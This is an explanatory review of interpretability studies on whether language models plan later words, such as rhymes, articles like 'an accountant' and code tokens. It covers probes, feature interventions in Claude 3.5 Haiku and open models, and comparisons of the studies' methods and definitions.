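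A model's future output can be just as readable from its hidden states when it acts from habit as when it plans. For example, a coding agent might run the tests after every edit. A rigid routine like this is easier to predict than a plan that may change with each new result, so a probe for future output is poorly suited to telling planning from habit.

A representation can help produce a later word without being a plan in the full sense. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already contain "Austin", and deleting it might stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the representation didn't shape the words before "Austin", as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires. Rhyming verse is a better place to look for planning because a line often has to lead up to its rhyme, and researchers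 have both read and altered the rhymes that models were about to write.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model used the information the probe detected for one of the six properties that Dong and colleagues studied. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the responses with one of the four most common animals and trained probes to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 (1 is perfect) in every layer but the first, close to the original result. The scores were near 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the others.

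They then paired prompts that had led to different animals. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the last position, in every layer, with those from the second. If the information at that position determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model tested. In more than 70 per cent, the animal did not change. The swap worked somewhat better in Llama 3 8B than in the Qwen3 models.

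So the probe could read the animal from a hidden state that had little influence on which animal the model wrote. One likely reason is that the story suggests an animal. If the first sentence mentions a pond, the hidden state at the end of the prompt will reflect the pond, and a probe can learn that stories that mention ponds tend to mention frogs later. The model may choose the frog only when it reaches that word, using the same sentence again.

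The swap does not completely rule out a plan, because it left the rest of the prompt untouched, and a choice that the model had also stored at earlier positions could have survived. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several representations contribute to the choice, one would have to change all of them. Their second reason to doubt that the model planned is that the words before the animal fit almost any animal. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but a rabbit or a kitten could also be small and curious.

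They did not repeat the test for the other five properties. Dong and colleagues leave open whether any of the information they found influences the response.

### Horizon and alternative continuations

A probe with enough capacity can also mislead, because it may calculate the answer from facts in a hidden state even if the network never did. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much information hidden states at different positions share, instead of training a probe to predict a chosen property.

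They first compressed the hidden states. A separate network sorted each group of them into one of a limited number of codes, such that a second network could roughly reconstruct the originals from the code. The researchers then counted how often each code for the prompt, A, occurred together with each code for a later position, B, and calculated the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

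where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. If there are two equally common codes at each position and the first always determines the second, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80 per cent of the time it is about 0.28 bits, and if they are unrelated it is zero. Compression discards some information and the result depends on the number of codes, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within one task and do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

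The researchers trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-3 model on two artificial tasks. In one, the network continued sentences from an invented grammar. The hidden states of the given text shared the most information with the first token the network wrote, and about a fifth as much with the tenth token after that. In the other, the network found a path between two points on a map, given as a shuffled list of links. Paths had four points in the short version and six in the long one, including the start and the goal. In this task, the shared information did not fall steadily. On the short maps, the hidden states of the prompt shared more information with the second stop than with the first.

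The researchers suggest that the network may have worked backwards from the goal, as a person might. But some of this pattern could come directly from the prompt. In their sample map, two correct paths and a dead end leave the start, while only the correct paths reach the goal. A reader could therefore use the list of links to narrow down the last stop more than the first, without tracing any path. Hidden states were informative further ahead in one task than in the other, so a single figure for a model's planning horizon would be misleading.

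Each map had two correct paths and one incorrect path that shared no stops with them, so the researchers could test whether a network that wrote one correct path had also represented the other. On the short maps, the hidden states of the prompt shared about 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the incorrect one. On the long maps, the ratio was only 1.45. Networks trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 on the short maps and 1.8 on the long maps, and the researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

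Copying the prompt cannot explain these ratios, because the prompt contained the links of all three paths. The networks must have represented something that distinguished the correct paths, such as which points connect to the goal. But representing only the points directly linked to the goal might be enough. These make up half of the intermediate stops on a short path but only a quarter on a long one, which could be why the ratio fell. The result is reasonable evidence that these small networks kept information about more than one continuation, but it does not show that they compared the continuations before choosing.

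### Words a model is disposed to say

A newer method looks for words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces it as the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers estimated how a small change in the hidden state h at position t affects the last layer's hidden state at that position and every later one, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

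J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words. Because J is an average over many texts, the words high on the list are those the hidden state would generally make the model more likely to write. The list is not a forecast of what the model will write in this case.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. As it counted, the lens picked up words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress but appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's list switched to the token that Claude was about to write only in the last few layers. So a representation of a word that a model could say is not necessarily a plan to say it. The lens mainly covers concepts that correspond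 to a single token, and its results are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

Unlike most of the probing results, this work includes evidence that the model uses the representations the researchers read. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When the researchers deleted these representations, most of the improvement disappeared, so the model's disposition to state these principles when asked had influenced its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations.

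According to Anthropic, which develops Claude, these representations affect performance on tasks that need flexible reasoning, but most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and using correct grammar, does not involve them. Claude still conversed normally when researchers prevented it from using them. If Claude prepares for later words in ordinary sentences, it must therefore do so largely by other means.

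## Changing a planned word inside the model

A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could improvise word by word and find a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it. Both methods may produce equally good couplets, so researchers change the model's representation of the rhyme before it writes the second line and check which words change.

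### The carrot and the rabbit

The strongest result for a commercially deployed model comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any point. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, so the researchers could trace which ones had made "rabbit" more likely. Because the second network only approximates Haiku, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

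The trace led back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made Haiku more likely to end the line with "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". They could also make Haiku end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it" or relate to the story, by inserting features for that word.

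The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted "green" at each position in turn, but the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. If inserting "green" simply made the word more likely from then on, it should have worked at later positions too.

The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line. They activated features for comparisons, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a", and so helped produce "like" three words before "rabbit" at the end of the line. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit".

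Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, Haiku's second line ended in "night" when nothing was inserted. With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it described the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit.

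The earlier words in these lines prepare for the last one, but in other lines they hardly do, as when a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". The 70 per cent figure therefore measures how often the inserted word appeared, not how often Haiku wrote a line that suited it.

The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line around its last word, but weak evidence about how often it does so when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or the second network may have lacked the right features. The researchers also say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

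### Two conditions and an accountant

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen used the Haiku result to define latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. On their definition, a model that has read n tokens is planning only if it has a representation of a later word or concept t that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
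- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context in which t fits.

Choosing the next token does not count, since k must be greater than 1. "Austin" did not meet the second condition in the sentence about the capital of Texas.

The simplest case tested needs only one word of preparation. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and must continue with "a" or "an". The right choice depends on "accountant", which the model has not yet written. In Qwen3 14B, the largest model analysed this way, features related to accounting were active at the word "is". These features activated others that promote "an" and the start of "accountant". The model then wrote "an accountant".

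The full test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". A model that always chose "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. All the models usually chose "a" when it was right. Qwen3 14B also chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and those with 4 and 8 billion were in between.

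Smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a second task, the prompt described some animals and gave the number that had left, and the model had to state how many remained. That number determines whether the sentence needs "is" or "are". The small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The 8-billion-parameter model already chose "is" correctly every time on this task, so the size at which this kind of planning becomes reliable depends on the task.

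Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned word. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly written it. Raising them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly written "a". This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not have this effect, and changing the planned word's features made little difference when the right article was "a". Models seem to rely on the planned word mainly when it requires the rarer article.

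A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers boosted the planned word's features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker and did as much harm as good. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article.

In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer features for the planned word were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. Boosting the features that were active could correct the article, so these models had at least part of the mechanism. They often didn't represent the later word strongly enough before they produced the article.

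The ability varied across languages. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. They had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features made little difference. They chose "la" correctly at most about 60 per cent of the time. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. In ten such sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The models then produced the new noun's measure word in about 20 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

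### Couplets and stories in Qwen3

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. To test whether models plan further ahead, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, so that the models they tested could not complete the couplets from memory. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a rhyming second line about 60 per cent of the time.

The model seemed to rhyme with little planning. In one poem, the first line ended in "stayed" and the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The researchers found little activity related to the rhyme during the first half of that line. Then features that recognise the approaching end of a line became active. These features made the network take the rhyme's sound from the end of the first line, and this sound led to "laid". When the researchers boosted the features, the larger models rhymed more than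 two words early. When the researchers suppressed them, the models mostly failed to rhyme.

To test forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for another poem's rhyme sound. The larger models then ended the next line with the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. The intervention also changed the middle of that line, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models this change was larger than random variation.

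A change to the middle of a line does not necessarily make the new rhyme more likely to follow. To test whether it did, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both, which suggests that the changed wording did not lead up to it. When the researchers stopped steering, the model ended nearly 60 per cent of the changed lines with the original rhyme, so the new wording was still compatible with it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets.

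For a few poems, however, some circuits in the larger models contained features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night", that became active before a phrase like "in the night". The researchers boosted these features while the models continued simple children's stories. In one story, a girl went for a walk and saw a cat. Without boosting, the model continued with "and started to follow it". When the "night" feature was boosted, it continued with "in the night". Boosting "dream" produced "a recurring dream".

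Larger models more often produced coherent text that contained the chosen word and adapted the preceding words to it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10 per cent of outputs met all three conditions.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Hanna and Ameisen changed the model's representation of the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line, which the second line must rhyme with. This is close to changing the poem itself, so even a model that used the rhyme only when choosing its final word would end the second line differently. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If the rhyme is represented there, the network must have moved or computed that information before starting the new line.

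In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from either the line break or the first word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probe did much better. In Gemma 3, the largest difference in accuracy between the two positions rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In ordinary text, the probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than predictions from word frequencies.

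Ma and Rui tested whether the models used this information by replacing hidden states. In one pair of prompts, a woman felt a sudden sense of "fright" or "fear", and both second lines began with "and hoped that". While the model processed the "fright" prompt, they inserted the hidden state from the "fear" prompt at one position and layer. If the replacement succeeded, the model finished the line with a rhyme for "fear", such as "appear".

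Replacing the hidden state at the rhyme word worked in nearly all but the smallest models. Replacing it at the line break worked only in Gemma 3 27B, where a replacement at the best layer redirected 63 per cent of completions to the new rhyme. As the replacement moved to later layers, its effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30, while its effect at the line break rose. In the other 13 models, even replacing the hidden states at the line break in every layer produced the new rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time. These models seem to go back to the rhyme word while writing the second line.

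Ma and Rui traced the change in Gemma to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. Three heads at the line break attended almost exclusively to the rhyme word. Changing those three had almost no effect, but changing two more as well redirected 46 per cent of the completions. A stricter test changed only the information passing from the rhyme word through these five heads. It redirected 57 per cent, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the line break. Changing random sets of heads never produced the new rhyme.

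The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The success rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast between Gemma and the other large models is much larger than this uncertainty, and a second method with far more prompts also showed it.

The five heads may only copy the sound of "fright" to a more convenient place. Haiku's line break held features for particular words, such as "rabbit", whereas the Gemma experiment measured only whether the last word had the new sound. Ma and Rui also did not test whether the words before it led up to the rhyme. Their result meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, forward planning, but does not establish whether the second is met.

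An inactive line break also doesn't rule out planning. A model could attend to "fright" each time it chooses a word and favour words that lead to a suitable rhyme, without storing the rhyme at the break.

### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

Jim Maar and colleagues tested the words before the rhyme more directly in *What's the plan?*. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and ten families of rhymes. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they added a vector to one hidden state:

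s = 1.5 × (average h for the new rhyme − average h for the old rhyme)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, averaged over 85 first lines with the same rhyme. With s added at the last word of the first line, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, except for the models that were worst at rhyming. For example, without s, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

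The same vector applied at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results, though they did not test Gemma 2.

To check whether a line led up to its rhyme, the researchers removed its last word and showed the model the rest without the first line. For example, a model that had written "trick" to rhyme with "brick" now saw only "And stood for years, enduring every". It no longer had a reason to rhyme, so if it still chose a word with that sound unusually often, the fragment itself must have favoured the sound. All 23 models chose the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. When the line had been written after a push towards a new rhyme, they chose the new rhyme at a similar rate.

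The subject of the poem could explain part of this. A first line ending in "light" may be about the moon, which makes "night" a natural end for the second line whether or not the model planned a rhyme. The pushed lines partly rule this out, because the model still had the old first line in front of it when it wrote them. But the vector s came from 85 poems with the new rhyme, so it may also encode some of those poems' usual subjects.

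This result and Hanna and Ameisen's seem to conflict because the two tests measured different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could recover the rhyme only from the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and pushed the model towards the new rhyme as it chose the last word. That push could produce the rhyme after almost any line and so hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Hanna and Ameisen's test can therefore detect strong preparation but may miss a slight tendency that Maar and colleagues' test can detect.

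Measurements inside the models suggest that any preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected word choice only near the end of that line. In four couplets, changing these two heads alone reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the vector's effect on the choice between two continuations. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 also returned to the rhyme late in the line. A model that retrieves the rhyme a few words before the end could write "bathed in a golden" to reach "light" without having planned the rest of the line.

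Maar and colleagues also pushed models towards different answers to questions, such as "a heart" instead of "an eye". The article ("a" or "an") changed along with the noun in all 23 models, including those with 1 billion parameters. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's test, in which the smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a", because a model that fails to choose "an" unaided may still write it more often after a strong push towards a noun that needs it. The experiment shows that the later noun and the article are connected inside the model, but not that the model normally uses this connection well.

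### The last moment before the rhyme

In two studies of small models, the effect of an intervention depended heavily on where researchers made it. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used features like those in the Haiku experiment to change rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, a line ended in "about" and the next began with "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the original rhyme and inserted one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word rose to 46 per cent when the insertion was at the final position of the prompt, but stayed near 5 in 100 million when it was anywhere else.

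The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku result, with a single position controlling the rhyme. According to a July 2026 correction, that position in Haiku was the line break, with a whole line still to write, while in the small models it was the last position before the rhyme word. Further experiments found that the line break had no causal effect in the small models. Inserting "around" just before a model chooses its next word can make it write "around", but there are no words in between that a plan could have affected.

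Jacopin's main claim is that the models commit to a choice early in the network's layers, rather than early in the text, and do not reverse it. In Gemma 2 2B, inserting a contradictory feature in the last layers, at up to twice the original strength, did not change the choice. This could happen within the computation of a single word, so it is weak evidence about whether a model prepares for words further ahead.

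Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promoted a later word. Suppressing such a feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the later word, and stop the later word from appearing.

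No features in the poem passed the test. The features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word, where they seem to have combined cues about sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The line also reads as improvised, since "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit.

The same model sometimes passed the test when it wrote computer code. Nainani and colleagues used 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from 0. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma and then an instruction to sort by element 1. When the researchers intervened before the comma to suppress features that promoted "1", the model closed the bracket instead and left out the instruction, and the program failed.

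The comma is a good place to look for planning, because it is needed only if an instruction will follow. But the feature may have represented the request to sort by the second element rather than the later token "1". Suppressing the feature would then have removed part of the task from the model's computation, with the same result.

Another example is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, and it used the formula

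T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

Suppressing a feature that promoted "2" made the model switch from this formula to a wrong one that builds each number from the one before. Nainani and colleagues interpret the feature as a plan for the 2 in "n + 2". However, the feature was active in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt, when the network has done little to combine information about the task, let alone select a formula.

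Across the programming problems, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The researchers left some cases undecided, for example because the later word already appeared in the prompt.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the rhyming experiments. Its last column shows whether the researchers found that the words before the rhyme prepared for it.

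| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the last word | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | Inserted word in 70% of cases | Clear in some examples |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features at the end of line one | New rhyme in up to about 40% | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Hidden state at the line break | 63% in Gemma 3 27B, little in the rest | Not measured |
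| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Hidden state at the last word of line one | New rhyme about as often as normal rhymes | Above chance in all |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Word features just before the rhyme | Large | No words in between |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features for the later word | Only at the last word | None found |

Some of the differences come from the models themselves. Ma and Rui tested 14 models with the same method and found an active line break in only one. Size alone does not explain this, because Maar and colleagues found the effect in Gemma 2 9B, while Ma and Rui did not find it in Llama 3.1 70B. The way the models divide text into tokens does not explain it either. Gemma 3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and showed no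 effect. Something else in the design or training of the two Gemma models must matter, but nobody has identified it.

Within a model family, larger models generally did better. In Qwen3, forward planning improved before backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their errors. They also cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, and suggest that reinforcement learning may increase it.

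The evidence on whether instruction training improves planning is mixed. Instruction-trained models scored higher on most of Maar and colleagues' measures. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B also planned when writing code, but less effectively than the instruction-trained version. In Qwen3, instruction training improved the choice between "is" and "are" but slightly worsened the choice between "a" and "an".

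Other differences in the results come from the methods. A search for features can find a plan only if the second network has a feature for it, so Nainani and colleagues' negative result on the carrot poem is weaker than it looks. Averaged vectors don't have this limitation, but they may change several things at once, including the poem's subject. Jacopin reports that six methods that don't use such features all failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The July correction limits this finding to the methods tested, since Maar and colleagues succeeded with averaged vectors at the last word of the first line.

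The two definitions of planning also differ. Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to suit the later one, whereas Nainani and colleagues require only that they change when the later word's features are suppressed. A disruption that makes the model write something unrelated could meet this looser requirement. But Nainani and colleagues also require a change in a token between the next one and the planned one, which Hanna and Ameisen do not. If "accountant" were a single token, "an accountant" would have no such token, so Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case of planning would not count under this definition.

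All the open models in these experiments are smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and Haiku is two years old. If planning continues to increase with model size, these results may understate what current models do, though the contrast between Gemma and Llama is a reason not to extrapolate from size alone.

### Planned words or learned phrases

A sceptic could explain "an accountant" as a learned phrase, like the film title that researchers decoded from GPT-J's hidden states. The description of someone who handles financial records would trigger the phrase, and the model would write it out from the first word. The feature for "accountant" would then be part of the phrase's representation, so removing it would make "an" less likely.

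Hanna and Ameisen reply with the animal problems, where the model writes "there is 1 dog" after four of five dogs leave. They consider it much less plausible that "is 1" is a single learned unit. The prompt also has no familiar description to match, so the model has to subtract before it can choose the verb. When the researchers removed the features for "1" and other planned numbers, the models became less likely to choose "is" where it was correct.

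The reply is good evidence that the verb depends on a computed result, but does not completely rule out learned phrases. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the larger models often changed the number to match. Given "is" where several animals remained, they tended to write "1", although smaller models still gave the right number. The larger models had evidently learned a strong two-way link between "is" and "1". They may do the subtraction first and then use this link to choose the verb. That would still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the model would be looking only one word ahead and would not need to compare possible continuations.

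The prose results fit the sceptic's reading better. "In the night" and "recurring dream" are common phrases, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may plan for a word by promoting familiar sequences that end in it. A stored phrase is less likely to explain the Haiku couplet. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" is hardly a stock expression, although "like a" is common before an animal. Suppressing one candidate rhyme also made Haiku reorganise the line around another.

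Made-up words would better distinguish the two explanations. The prompt could list two invented job titles, "oblin" for someone who tunes sirens and "toblin" for someone who paints them, without an article before either. The model would then complete "Someone who tunes sirens is". It cannot have learned "an oblin" in training, so it could reliably write "an" only by using the title it was about to write. The researchers could then replace the model's representation of "oblin" with that of "toblin" and check whether the article changed to "a" before the new title appeared.
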